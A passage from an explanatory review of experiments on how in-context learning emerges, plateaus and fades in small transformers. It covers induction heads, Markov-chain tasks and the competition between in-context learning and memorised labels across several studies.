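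Raising the share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With 90% of the sequences bursty, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and so did a further increase to 12,800, made by rotating and mirroring the images. In-context learning also grew stronger when each character had several possible labels, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence, and when the drawings of a character varied more. The effect of varied drawings surprised the researchers because the variation makes the whole task harder, but it hampered memorising more than looking back through the sequence. All of these changes make a stored link between character and label harder to learn or less useful.

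No model in these experiments was good at both kinds of learning, although large language models are. Chan and colleagues then made some characters much more common than others, following Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the character ranked x is proportional to 1/x^α and α sets the degree of skew.

- At α = 0 all 12,800 characters are equally rare, and the model learned only from the context.
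- At α = 1 the ten most common characters supply about 29% of the draws, and the other 12,790 share the rest. The model recalled the labels of the ten common characters from its weights and still learned new characters from the context.
- At α = 3 the three most common characters supply 97% of the draws, and in-context learning disappeared.

The model did not memorise the rare characters at any exponent. Word frequencies in natural languages follow Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, so the middle result is suggestive. But Chan and colleagues warn that the best exponent may depend on the training set-up, and they varied the skew in only one set-up.

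They also replaced the transformer with two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a summary forward. These had the same depth, layer size and number of parameters as the transformer, and the researchers tried a wide range of training settings. None did better than chance on the in-context test. They also recalled labels less well than the transformer, so a stronger preference for memorising can't explain the failure. The result shows that this training data was not enough for those networks, but it does not show that recurrent networks are incapable of in-context learning.

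### Why nested choices make learning sudden

Chan and colleagues measured what their models could do but did not examine the mechanism. Gautam Reddy (2023), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning in an In-Context Classification Task*, simplified the task enough to identify it. He replaced the images with points scattered around random centres, one for each class. Each sequence alternates points and labels and ends with a new point, as in x₁ 3, x₂ 7, x₃ 1, x₄ 5, x₅. If x₅ lies close to x₂, the correct label is 7.

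Each item was its class's centre plus random noise of size ε, rescaled to a length of about 1. The value of ε controlled how much the members of a class varied. Two items from the same class had a similarity of about 1/(1 + ε²), which is 0.99 for ε = 0.1 and 0.5 for ε = 1. The network had two attention layers, followed by a small MLP that chose the label.

Burstiness, the number of classes and the skew had much the same effects on this small network as on the larger one. In-context learning appeared abruptly, when an induction head formed. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this single jump with the same kind of network and found the attention patterns of an induction circuit in its two layers.

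Reddy attributes the sudden appearance of in-context learning to soft choices nested inside one another. As an invented example, suppose that each label can attend to eight positions, and that its attention to the item just before it determines how clearly it carries that item's mark. The final item then divides its attention among four labels, and the right label's score is a match strength multiplied by the clarity of its mark. At the start, the first layer spreads its attention evenly and the match strength is zero, so the right label gets 25% of the final item's attention.

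Raising the first layer's score for the preceding item from 0 to 4 increases the clarity of the mark from 0.13 to 0.89, but the right label still gets 25%, because the second layer doesn't use the mark. Raising only the match strength to 4 brings the label's share to 35%, and raising both brings it to 92%. Each part therefore helps little until the other is partly in place, so training strengthens both slowly at first. As each part grows, training strengthens the other faster. Reddy's model adds a third choice of the same kind, in which the classifier turns the copied label into a prediction, and the three develop in sequence.

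Reddy also followed quantities inside the network that change before accuracy does, but such measurements don't show what holds the jump back.

### Holding parts of the network fixed

Singh and colleagues used an intervention called clamping. They fixed some of a network's internal values, such as the attention pattern of one head, from the start of training and let the rest of the network learn with those values in place. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with eight heads in its second layer, on randomly relabelled A 0 B 1 A sequences made from 50 Omniglot characters and 5 labels.

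The loss first settled near 0.69 nats, the value for a fifty–fifty guess. The model had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence, but it couldn't yet tell which, so it was right about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. It was therefore making crude use of its context before it had working induction heads. The loss then fell abruptly almost to zero as induction heads formed, and the model also solved sequences with characters or label pairs it had never seen in training.

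Several second-layer heads became induction heads. Removing any one of them from the finished model had almost no effect, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The model reached about 98% accuracy with the strongest head on and the other seven switched off, and also about 98% with only those seven on. The heads add to one another's effect, and each can largely make up for the loss of another. Removing one head at a time, as in the 2022 ablations, can therefore miss most of the heads' effect.

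The spare heads do speed up training. Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the beginning. Every one learned the task, but more slowly than the full network. The first layer had three previous-token heads, which were not tied to particular induction heads. Each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads by itself.

To find out what delays the drop, the researchers kept only the strongest induction head and clamped different parts of the circuit.

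| Part held fixed from the start | Part left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Where the previous-token head attends | Everything else | Nearly the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
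| Previous-token head and copying | Matching in the induction head | Nearly smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

They conclude that three sub-circuits must work together. One attends to the previous token and writes it into the residual stream, one matches the current token with that record, and one copies the label to the output. The model learned matching or copying fairly smoothly when the rest of the circuit already worked, but learning two or three sub-circuits together produced a plateau and then a drop in the loss. Researchers had suspected that the first two sub-circuits caused the delay, but had usually assumed that copying was easy to learn.

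Singh and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a toy problem in which three quantities must multiply to a target. Suppose the quantities are single numbers a, b and c, all starting at 0.1, with a target product of 1 and the loss ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then pushes a upward in proportion to bc(1 − abc), which is about 0.01. If c is already 1, this rises to about 0.1, and if b and c are both 1, it is 0.9. Training is slow at first because the starting point is near a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss can still fall.

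The data affect the three sub-circuits differently. More characters delayed the drop by slowing matching, while copying was unaffected. More labels delayed it by slowing copying, and matching took no longer. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models. They didn't test this. In a language model the same tokens serve as both items and labels, so a larger vocabulary could slow both operations.

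Clamping is limited as evidence about ordinary training because it gives the remaining parts perfect inputs from the first step, whereas in an unaltered network every part learns from the poor and changing output of the others. The experiment shows that the parts are easy to learn separately. Together with the toy problem, this makes their interaction a likely cause of the plateau.

### A new Markov chain in every sequence

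In all of these tasks, the right answer is certain once the model has found the matching item. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) chose a task in which the model can at best predict the probabilities of the next symbol. They generated each training sequence from a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. They drew new transition probabilities at random for every sequence, so the model could learn them only from the sequence itself. Most of their chains had two or three symbols, and the sequences were 100 symbols long.

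Take the two-symbol sequence

B B B B A A A B B B B A

and three ways of predicting what comes next.

| Strategy | Evidence it uses | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Single-token counts | 4 of the 12 symbols are A | 4/12 ≈ 0.33 |
| Pair counts | A followed A twice, and B followed A once | (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60 |

The pair strategy adds one to each count because all transition probabilities were equally likely before the sequence began, so the best prediction starts out even across the symbols and shifts as evidence accumulates. The exact best version of the single-token strategy has no simple formula, so the table gives the plain share. A textbook induction head that spreads its attention evenly over the three symbols that followed an A would give 2/3, close to the best answer. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

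They trained two-layer attention-only transformers and compared each model's predictions with the three strategies throughout training. At first the models predicted roughly uniformly. The loss soon fell to the level of single-token counts, then improved only slightly for a long time. Then it dropped quickly to nearly the best possible value, and the predictions came to match the pair strategy. By this time the two layers worked as an induction circuit. Ten models with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the timing of the drops varied. One-layer models never did noticeably better than single-token counts, even with eight times as much training.

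When each symbol depended on the two before it, a model with three heads per layer first made uniform predictions, then used counts of single tokens, then of pairs, and finally of triples. Models with a single head did not get past pairs.

### Whether the simpler strategy gets in the way

Edelman and colleagues changed the chains to test whether learning single-token counts helps or hinders a model in learning pair counts, since the order of the stages doesn't show which. In a two-symbol chain where A and B are equally likely to repeat, each makes up half the sequence in the long run, so single-token counts don't help predict the next symbol. Models trained on chains close to this kind skipped the long plateau and learned the pair strategy much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

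This suggests that the simpler strategy causes a delay, but the change also affected the pair signal. In a two-symbol chain, the correlation between neighbouring symbols equals the sum of the two repeat probabilities minus 1. Its average absolute value is one third if the two probabilities are random and independent, and one half if they are always equal. The altered chains therefore gave models a clearer pair pattern to learn, which could account for some of the gain in speed.

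The researchers' theory supports the idea of a delay more directly. They analysed a simplified model in which each earlier symbol is a vote for itself as the next symbol. Two sets of weights determine how much each vote counts. Position weights, which stand in for the first layer, determine how far back from the voting symbol the model looks. A comparison matrix, which stands in for the second layer, determines how closely the symbol found there should resemble the current one. If the model looks back one place and requires an exact match, the votes are pair counts, which in the example are two for A and one for B. If it looks at the voting symbol itself and accepts any symbol, the votes are single-token counts, four for A and eight for B.

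Edelman and colleagues started all the weights equal and calculated the first two training steps for two-symbol chains. The first step pushes the comparison matrix towards exact matches about four times as strongly as towards mismatches. The position weights grow most for the voting symbol itself, not the previous one. Combined with a comparison matrix that is still nearly flat, this produces the single-token strategy. In the second step, once the matrix favours matches, the weight for looking back one place grows more than the rest. For chains in which both symbols repeat equally often, the initial push towards the voting symbol disappears, which fits the faster learning in the experiment.

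The calculation also predicts that, during training, the position weights grow for looking back one, three or five places but much less for two or four, even though only looking back one place is useful in the end. The researchers then found this pattern in real transformers. It arises because symbols n places apart have a correlation of rⁿ. In a chain that tends to alternate, r is negative and so is r³, but r² is positive. Looking back three places therefore gives a weak version of the right answer in every chain, but looking back two is misleading in chains that alternate.

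The simplified model spends little or no time at the single-token stage, so it does not reproduce the long plateau in transformers. Edelman and colleagues also prove that two training steps can reach the pair strategy, but only with chosen learning rates and a switch to special chains for the second step. In the main text, the first step needs the larger learning rate, but in the proof it has the smaller one, so this result can't explain why the second drop comes so late.

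*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited training data and did not explore how their models cope when the distribution of chains changes. The criticism about changing distributions is only partly fair, because they did test their models on two other kinds of chain. The assumption of unlimited data matters for comparisons with language models, because a model trained on a finite set can memorise particular sequences.

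### Inferring the task as well as copying

A model can't complete a prompt such as "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Peru" by copying, because the answer isn't in the prompt. Minegishi and colleagues designed an artificial version of this task using three tables, each assigning one of 32 labels at random to each of 64 classes of points. Every sequence used one table and showed four items with their labels, followed by an item not among the four. If the sequence is "a 5, b 2, c 9, d 1, e", the answer is the label for e in whichever table contains the four pairs. The model must store all three tables and work out which one applies.

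With one head in each of its two attention layers, the network learned in three phases. Each had its own circuit.

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Final item attends to itself | Final item attends to itself |
| 2 | About 75% | Final item attends to the labels | Final item attends to itself |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its own item | Final item attends to the labels |

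In the first phase, the model ignores the examples and chooses among the three labels that the tables give for the final item, so its accuracy is about one in three. In the second phase, it uses the labels but not the items they belong to. In the third, it joins each item to its label and can identify the table. When Minegishi and colleagues trained networks restricted to one phase's attention patterns, accuracy levelled off at the value for that phase. When they supplied the third phase's patterns from the start, accuracy rose to 100% in a single jump, which is good evidence that the attention patterns cause the plateaus.

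Using labels without their items can improve accuracy. Suppose there are two tables, each using every label exactly once, and item e has label 7 in one and 4 in the other. If a 4 appears among the examples, it belongs to some other item in the current table, so the answer for e must be 7. With K classes and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise, the model has to guess. Its accuracy is then ½ + 2/(K − 1), or 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to the second phase's circuit matched these predictions almost exactly.

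The formula gives only 53% for 64 classes, so it doesn't account for the 75% in the main experiment. The model probably also uses the four labels themselves as evidence about which table is in use. Because labels are assigned at random, a given label is common in one table and rare or absent in another.

Minegishi and colleagues connect this circuit with an earlier finding that language models still do well on few-shot prompts with random example labels. When they shuffled the labels among the examples, their network's accuracy rose during the second phase, as expected of a circuit that ignores which label goes with which example. They propose that language models contain similar circuits, but tested this idea only in their own network.

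Changing the data removed some phases. With more noise within classes, the tables were harder to memorise and the model skipped the second phase. At the highest noise level, it skipped the first phase too. With 16 or more examples, it reached 100% in one phase. When one table was much more common than the others, the model memorised that table first and learned the rest directly with the third circuit.

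The third circuit shares its first layer with the induction circuit, which pairs each item with the label that follows it. Its second layer gathers evidence from all the labels instead of copying one. The network therefore developed the pairing step on a task that never rewarded copying, which is consistent with the HAPAX result for function vector heads. Both mechanisms may need to link neighbouring tokens, which could help explain why they appear close together in training.

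### Smooth curves can hide sudden changes

Accuracy on Minegishi and colleagues' task rose smoothly in models with more than one head per layer. In a model with two heads, one kept the first phase's circuit while the other developed the third phase's. The second head's attention patterns still changed abruptly, and about 30,000 steps into training it briefly showed the second phase's pattern.

A large language model has hundreds of heads that develop in parallel, so a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden changes inside it.

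To check a real language model, Minegishi and colleagues gave the 48-layer GPT2-XL prompts with two labelled film reviews and a third to classify. Attention from labels to their reviews peaked in early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was higher in middle and later layers. This order matches the third circuit, but it is weak evidence that GPT2-XL contains that circuit, because the measurements are averages over all heads in a trained model and many other mechanisms would produce the same order.

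### What the tasks leave out of language

The two-layer tasks have the same basic structure. A model must first link neighbouring tokens and then use that link to choose what to read, and training stalls when one step can't be learned until the other is. Natural text has this structure too, but the experiments isolate it, which makes a sudden drop in the loss easier to produce and see.

The sequences are short and use few symbols. Singh and colleagues use 5 tokens per sequence and Edelman and colleagues use 100, whereas Anthropic's small models of 2022 processed up to 8,192 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Unlike ordinary text, the tasks with labels strictly alternate items and labels, so a model can learn from position alone which tokens belong together.

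A single skill also accounts for nearly all of the remaining loss in Singh and colleagues' task, which falls from 0.69 nats almost to zero when the induction head forms. A language model's loss falls by about 0.4 nats with a long context, out of a total of several, and many other abilities are improving at the same time. Copying is also less reliable in ordinary text. Singh and colleagues always put the answer in the sequence, but in the web text that Aoyama and colleagues measured, the token after a repeated one usually differed from the token that had followed it earlier, so a language model has to learn when to copy as well as how.

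None of the five tasks contains relations like the one between countries and their capitals. A language model completing a list of capitals can use what it has learned about countries in general. In these tasks, the artificial labels have no meaning, and the tables in Minegishi and colleagues' task are random, so knowing 63 entries doesn't help predict the last one.

The tasks also differ in whether a model can solve them by storing associations in its weights instead of learning from the context. Singh and colleagues and Edelman and colleagues designed tasks that prevent this. Chan and colleagues and Reddy kept the labels fixed, so both strategies could give the right answer, which is closer to the situation in language. In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, a model that at first relied on its context shifted towards its weights as training continued.

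## Small experiments on how in-context learning fades

In the runs where Chan and colleagues saw a model shift from using its context to using its weights, some training sequences did not contain the answer, so the model had to memorise labels to do well on them. In the main experiment of *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023), every sequence contained the answer, so a model could solve the whole task by looking it up, without memorising labels. Singh and colleagues trained the network for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as Chan and colleagues had.

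### A peak and a slow decline

The transformer had 12 layers and learned from 1,600 handwritten characters. The researchers used Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences with fixed labels, and again tested in-context learning on two characters labelled 0 and 1 at random.

Accuracy on this test peaked after the point where Chan and colleagues had stopped, then slowly declined. Meanwhile the training loss kept falling, and the model slowly got better at recalling labels from its weights. Accuracy on the training task was already 100%, so the usual measurements did not show the decline.

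The model did not memorise whole sequences. In 50 million steps of 32 sequences each, it saw 1.6 billion of roughly 2 × 10²⁷ possible sequences. (The paper gives 640 million, which does not match its batch size.) But it had to predict each character's label about a million times, which gave it ample opportunity to memorise the 1,600 character-label pairs.

Some tests reveal the decline earlier than others. In shorter runs with 12,800 characters, the standard test showed no decline. The researchers then swapped the labels of two characters in the prompt, so that the context supported one answer and the weights supported the other. On this test, the model followed the context less and less as training went on. This suggests that a model can start to rely on its weights before it loses the ability to use its context.

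### What speeds up or delays the decline

Singh and colleagues varied the model and the data, with two random seeds for each setting.

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About the same |
| Wider residual stream | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per character (10, 15, 20) | Higher | Faster |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | Much later | Slow |
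| Zipf exponent of 2 | In-context learning never appeared | – |
| Moderate L2 penalty | Present | None within the runs |

Adding characters makes each one rarer on average, and a moderate skew makes those in the tail rarer. Both changes slow memorising. To check that the number of characters mattered, and not just the number of images, the researchers compared two datasets of 256,000 images. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. They also replaced the drawings with token vectors from Meta's LLaMA language models, grouped into 3,200 classes. In-context learning then peaked lower and faded sooner, and in one run it never appeared. These inputs are closer to language, but the task was still to match items with labels.

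The L2 penalty adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. At moderate strength it stopped in-context learning from fading, and recall from the weights faded instead, which suggests that the in-context solution needs smaller weights. In-context learning still faded when the penalty covered only the attention layers, but it faded much less when the penalty covered only the MLPs or only the image encoder. Other research locates stored facts in the MLPs, so this fits the idea that in-context learning declines because memorised labels compete with it.

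The effect of width also fits, though less clearly. Extra width helped models trained only to memorise but did not consistently help models trained only to use the context. Singh and colleagues infer that a wider residual stream gives the two mechanisms more room, so they interfere less.

Singh and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that models memorise a task they can already solve in context because attention is soft. Softmax never gives the right token all of the attention, so some loss remains even when the top answer is always correct. Memorised labels don't have this limit, so storing them can reduce the loss further.

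### Memorised chains and inferred chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) made the competing strategies explicit in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. In Edelman and colleagues' experiment, each sequence came from a new Markov chain, so the model had no fixed set of chains to memorise. Park and colleagues instead drew a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten symbols, and trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from that set. They tested it on chains from the set and on new ones.

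They describe four strategies. A model can use counts of single symbols or of pairs, and it can use either kind for retrieval or inference. In retrieval, it works out which memorised chains the sequence probably came from and averages their predictions. In inference, it estimates the next symbol directly from the counts.

An invented two-symbol example shows why retrieval does better on the training set. Suppose the model has memorised two chains. A follows A 90% of the time in chain 1 and 20% of the time in chain 2. In the context, as in the earlier example, A followed A twice and B followed A once.

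- Inference from pairs gives 0.60 for another A, as before.
- Retrieval compares how well each chain explains the three transitions: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 against 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Chain 1 gets 72% of the weight, and the prediction is about 0.70.

If the sequence came from one of the two chains, retrieval predicts better on average than inference because it uses knowledge of which chains exist. On a new chain, its predictions can be far off. For example, if A follows A half the time, and does so in 10 of the 20 transitions from A in the context, inference predicts 0.50. Under retrieval, chain 2 is about 315 times as likely as chain 1, so the prediction is 0.20, and a longer context favors chain 2 even more strongly.

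The transformer used retrieval when trained on few chains and inference when trained on many. At intermediate numbers, it changed strategy during training. With 64 chains, it moved from single-symbol inference to pair inference as an induction head formed, and after about 1,000 steps pair retrieval slowly took over. Its predictions kept improving for the training chains but got worse for new ones. The general ability faded because retrieval worked better on the training data.

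To measure the mixture, Park and colleagues fitted the model's output as a weighted average of the four strategies, using only sequences from training chains. The same weights then predicted how the model's performance on new chains would rise and fall. This is a stronger result than the close fit on the training chains, because the researchers chose the weights to produce that fit. They could also reconstruct the memorised chains from the MLPs once retrieval had taken over, but not while the model was using pair inference.

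Their result for width differs from the 2023 result. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before pair inference appeared, probably because its extra parameters made memorising faster. Both studies found that width helps memorising, but their results differ on whether in-context learning suffers as a result. No experiment has varied the other differences between the studies one at a time.

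### A strategy that shares its parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied the internal workings of a network as its in-context learning faded. The network was a two-layer transformer with only attention heads. Each of the 12,800 characters in the training data had a fixed label, so character X might always have label 24 and Y label 25. Each sequence contained two labelled drawings and a query.

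| Prompt | What a correct or revealing answer requires | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| X 0, Y 1, X | Reading the pairing in the context | Ability lost |
| A 7, B 9, X | Recalling 24 with no help from the context | About 0.08% correct |
| A 24, B 9, X | Knowing that 24 belongs to X and finding it in the context | 98.7% correct |
| X 25, Y 24, X | 25 if the context decides, 24 if the weights do | 24 |

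The network's final strategy is to pick, from the labels in the context, the one that its weights associate with the query. Singh and colleagues call this "context-constrained in-weights learning". The network almost never recalls labels from its weights alone, scoring 0.08% on that test against a chance level of 0.008%. (The figure for the third prompt counts only the choice between the two labels present.) Retrieval in Park and colleagues' experiment similarly uses the context to select among memorised chains. Both models still read their context, but they can no longer learn an arbitrary new pairing from it.

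Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and copy it to the output. While in-context learning dominates, the two layers form an ordinary induction circuit. Later, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the previous token, and the second layer selects the label that belongs to the query.

Singh and colleagues tested this by combining weights from different points in training. They paired the second-layer weights from the end of training with the first-layer weights from each earlier checkpoint, and the network behaved much as the original had at that checkpoint, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at a checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing. In-context learning therefore fades because the first layer changes.

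The shared parts also explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the researchers reassigned labels in every sequence, so that memorising was useless, the network stayed on a plateau for a long time. It learned quickly when given second-layer weights from the end of an ordinary run. The in-context phase earlier in that run might have shaped those weights, so the researchers also tried weights from a network trained on data like the third prompt, where the context never gives the pairing. Only weights from between about 10 and 32 million sequences into that training helped. The final strategy therefore helps in-context learning only while it is partly formed. Once it had fully formed, switching to ordinary training data no longer produced in-context learning.

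### The minimal model

The researchers capture this with four vectors, learned by gradient descent on the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred vectors are the targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a mechanism works only when all its vectors match their targets. The vector a stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, and d for its role in the final strategy. Both mechanisms use b and c, which stand for the shared second layer. The first bracket is the loss of in-context learning, and the second factor is the loss of the final strategy. The two are multiplied, so success at either one lowers the total. The number μ, set to 0.1, is a small loss that in-context learning can never remove. The last term, with α = 0.1, penalises having a and d at once. The vector d has 160 entries and the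 others have 20, which makes d slower to learn.

Training is easier to follow if each vector is a single number with a target of 1. The loss starts at about 1.1, with everything near zero. Once b and c have reached 1, the loss depends only on a and d.

| a | d | First bracket | Second factor | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
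| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In-context learning peaks in the first row. The remaining loss of 0.1 makes d grow, which increases the penalty on a, so a falls back to zero. The loss drops at every stage. If μ is zero, the loss in the first row is already zero, so d doesn't grow and in-context learning stays.

The model assumes that the final strategy fits the data better and doesn't explain why, but it does suggest testing whether in-context learning lasts when the disadvantage μ is removed. Singh and colleagues proposed that the disadvantage arises because the drawing in the context differs from the query drawing, while a stored label is always the same. They retrained the network with the identical drawing in both places, and in-context learning persisted. This supports the 2023 conjecture about imperfect matching. The same change in the 12-layer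 set-up of 2023 also led to no sign of a decline, although in-context learning had not fully faded in the comparison run either.

The simulation also showed the other mechanism briefly getting worse as in-context learning formed, which the researchers had not designed into it. They then found the same brief worsening in the transformer's loss. Their detailed account holds for very small networks without MLPs. With MLPs and only five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and later came back, which the minimal model does not predict.

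### A race between two learning speeds

If memorising fits the training data best, the number of things to memorise should matter. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each sequence lists inputs and outputs of one linear rule, and the model predicts the next output. When the training data contained only a few rules, the models behaved as if no other rules existed. Above a certain number of rules, they behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the rule from the examples and also works for new rules.

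One explanation is that a network runs out of capacity when it has too many tasks to store. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested this on a network with one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each sequence contained 100 items, each labelled +1 or −1, and then repeated one of those items. There were K item–label pairs, with fixed labels. The network memorised the pairs when K was below about 10,000 and learned to use the context when K was above that.

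An MLP like the one in their network was able to memorise datasets of up to 50,000 pairs, judging by how fast its errors shrank, so capacity was not the limit. Their explanation rests on a simplified model in which the MLP and the attention head each contribute a score for the label, and the two scores add up. A number β measures how sharply the head matches items, and w how strongly it pushes the label it has read. Early in training they grow according to

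dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)  and  dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

Here N is the number of items in the context, and c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at about one half and falls as the MLP memorises, while c₂ stays between 0 and 1. As c₁ shrinks, the head learns more slowly. If the MLP finishes memorising first, the head never learns to use the context.

With unlimited pairs, the time the head needs is proportional to N e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the random starting value of β. Changing β₀ from 0.2 to −0.2 lengthens this time by about half. Nguyen and Reddy measured that the time the MLP needs grows as K^0.7. The threshold is where the two times are equal, so it should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. They found an exponent of 1.41 in the original transformer. They also trained about 250 networks close to the threshold. Most either learned to use the context fairly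 early or never did, as one would expect if random starting values decide whether the head or the MLP learns first.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) argues that capacity can matter too. It distinguishes two thresholds. The first depends on speed, because more varied data slow memorising but hardly affect how fast the general solution forms. The same competition can therefore appear to be decided by speed in some experiments and by capacity in others.

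### When the race continues after the first winner

Under Nguyen and Reddy's account, the network goes on memorising after it has learned to use the context, but very slowly, because little loss remains. In-context learning then fades only if training also penalises the head's weights. In their simplified model, w settles at

w = W(c₃/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty on w and W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by e to its own power. The quantity c₃ is close to 1 before the MLP has memorised anything and shrinks as it memorises. With λ = 0.001, the value of w is 5.2 at c₃ = 1, 1.7 at 0.01 and 0.09 at 0.0001. For a new item, about which the MLP knows nothing, these values give the right label a probability of about 99%, 85% and 52%. Without the penalty, w keeps growing and the ability lasts.

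This conflicts with the 2023 experiments, in which in-context learning faded without any L2 penalty. The difference is probably due to the data. Nguyen and Reddy repeat the same item exactly, whereas Singh and colleagues used different drawings of a character. Exact matching also made in-context learning last in the 2025 experiment. When the match is exact, the context leaves no error for memorising to remove, so something else has to favour memorising. When the match is imperfect, the stored labels fit better, which is enough to make in-context learning fade. In these studies, penalising the part of the model that memorises protects in-context learning, but penalising the attention layers does not.

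### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict the threshold and the fading with one formula. They studied linear regression, the classification of labelled items, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. For each setting, they defined two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that only the training tasks exist and weighs them by how well they fit the context. The generalising predictor assumes that a task can be any from the distribution that produced the training tasks. As the number of tasks and the length of training varied, the transformers behaved like one predictor or the other, with a clear boundary between the two.

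Their theory treats the model's output as an average of the two predictors, each weighted by its probability given the training so far. A predictor gets more weight the better it fits the data and less weight the more complex it is. The memorising predictor fits the training tasks better, but its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

In an example with invented numbers, each strategy's score is its loss per sequence times the number of training sequences, plus its complexity, and the strategy with the lower score wins. The generalising strategy has a complexity of 1,000 and the memorising one 100 per task. As the number of tasks grows, the memorised set resembles the whole distribution more closely, so the memorising strategy's advantage in loss shrinks.

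| Training tasks | Complexity of memorising | Its advantage in loss per sequence | Memorising becomes cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.30 | 0 sequences |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 90,000 sequences |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.02 | 4,950,000 sequences |

In the second row, dividing the extra complexity of 9,000 by 0.10 gives 90,000. If every run stops at one million sequences, there is a diversity threshold, since the models with 5 or 100 tasks memorise and the model with 1,000 generalises. The model with 100 tasks generalises at first but no longer does after 90,000 sequences. Both results reflect the same boundary, and the threshold rises with longer training. Here, ten times as many tasks delay the fading 55-fold. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise predicted and found that the delay grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

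Their formula assumes that loss falls as a power law in the amount of data, and has three parameters that they fitted to the transformers' behaviour. It predicted the next-token probabilities almost perfectly, including under conditions they had not used for the fit. That is impressive for so few parameters, but the formula only works for tasks in which researchers can write down both strategies exactly, which nobody can do for ordinary text. It also describes the network's outputs but not which heads produce them. Near the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy's networks split into two groups because learning speed differs from one random start to the next. A balance of fit and complexity does not by itself explain this split, because it assigns one outcome to each setting.

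### Familiar and unfamiliar tokens

A model can lose part of its in-context learning ability and keep the rest. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) distinguished in-context learning on familiar tokens from what they call structural in-context learning, which also works on tokens whose vectors are random and carry no information. Similarly, a reader can tell that "wug" is an adjective in "the gluck is wug" without having met either word.

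One group of researchers trained small transformers on artificial sentences in which a word's class could be worked out either from its position or from memory. The models' ability to use context to classify words represented by random vectors appeared early and then vanished for every distribution of words tested. On familiar tokens, the models mostly kept some use of context, except when the distribution was so skewed that rare words hardly occurred. The researchers found the same difference between random vectors and familiar tokens in a version of Chan and colleagues' labelling task where at least 5% of the labels were unreliable, so a memorised label was sometimes wrong. This probably kept the context useful throughout training, which was not the case in the 2023 experiments.

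Anand and colleagues then controlled the fading by resetting the table of token vectors to random values every 1,000 steps. The model could no longer rely on stored information about a word, and its accuracy on random vectors became nearly perfect, but it also stopped memorising. When the researchers reset the table only during the first part of training, the models kept the structural ability and still memorised common words. An L2 penalty did not have this effect, although it had preserved in-context learning in 2023. The two declines therefore need different remedies, because one comes from competition with memorised answers and the other seems to arise when the model stops encountering unfamiliar vectors in training.

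### Fading in models trained on natural text

Anand and colleagues found the structural decline in language models too. They used the MultiBERTs, models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides. At many checkpoints, they trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal vectors. For random vectors placed in sentences like "The dog is happy", the classifier's accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end.

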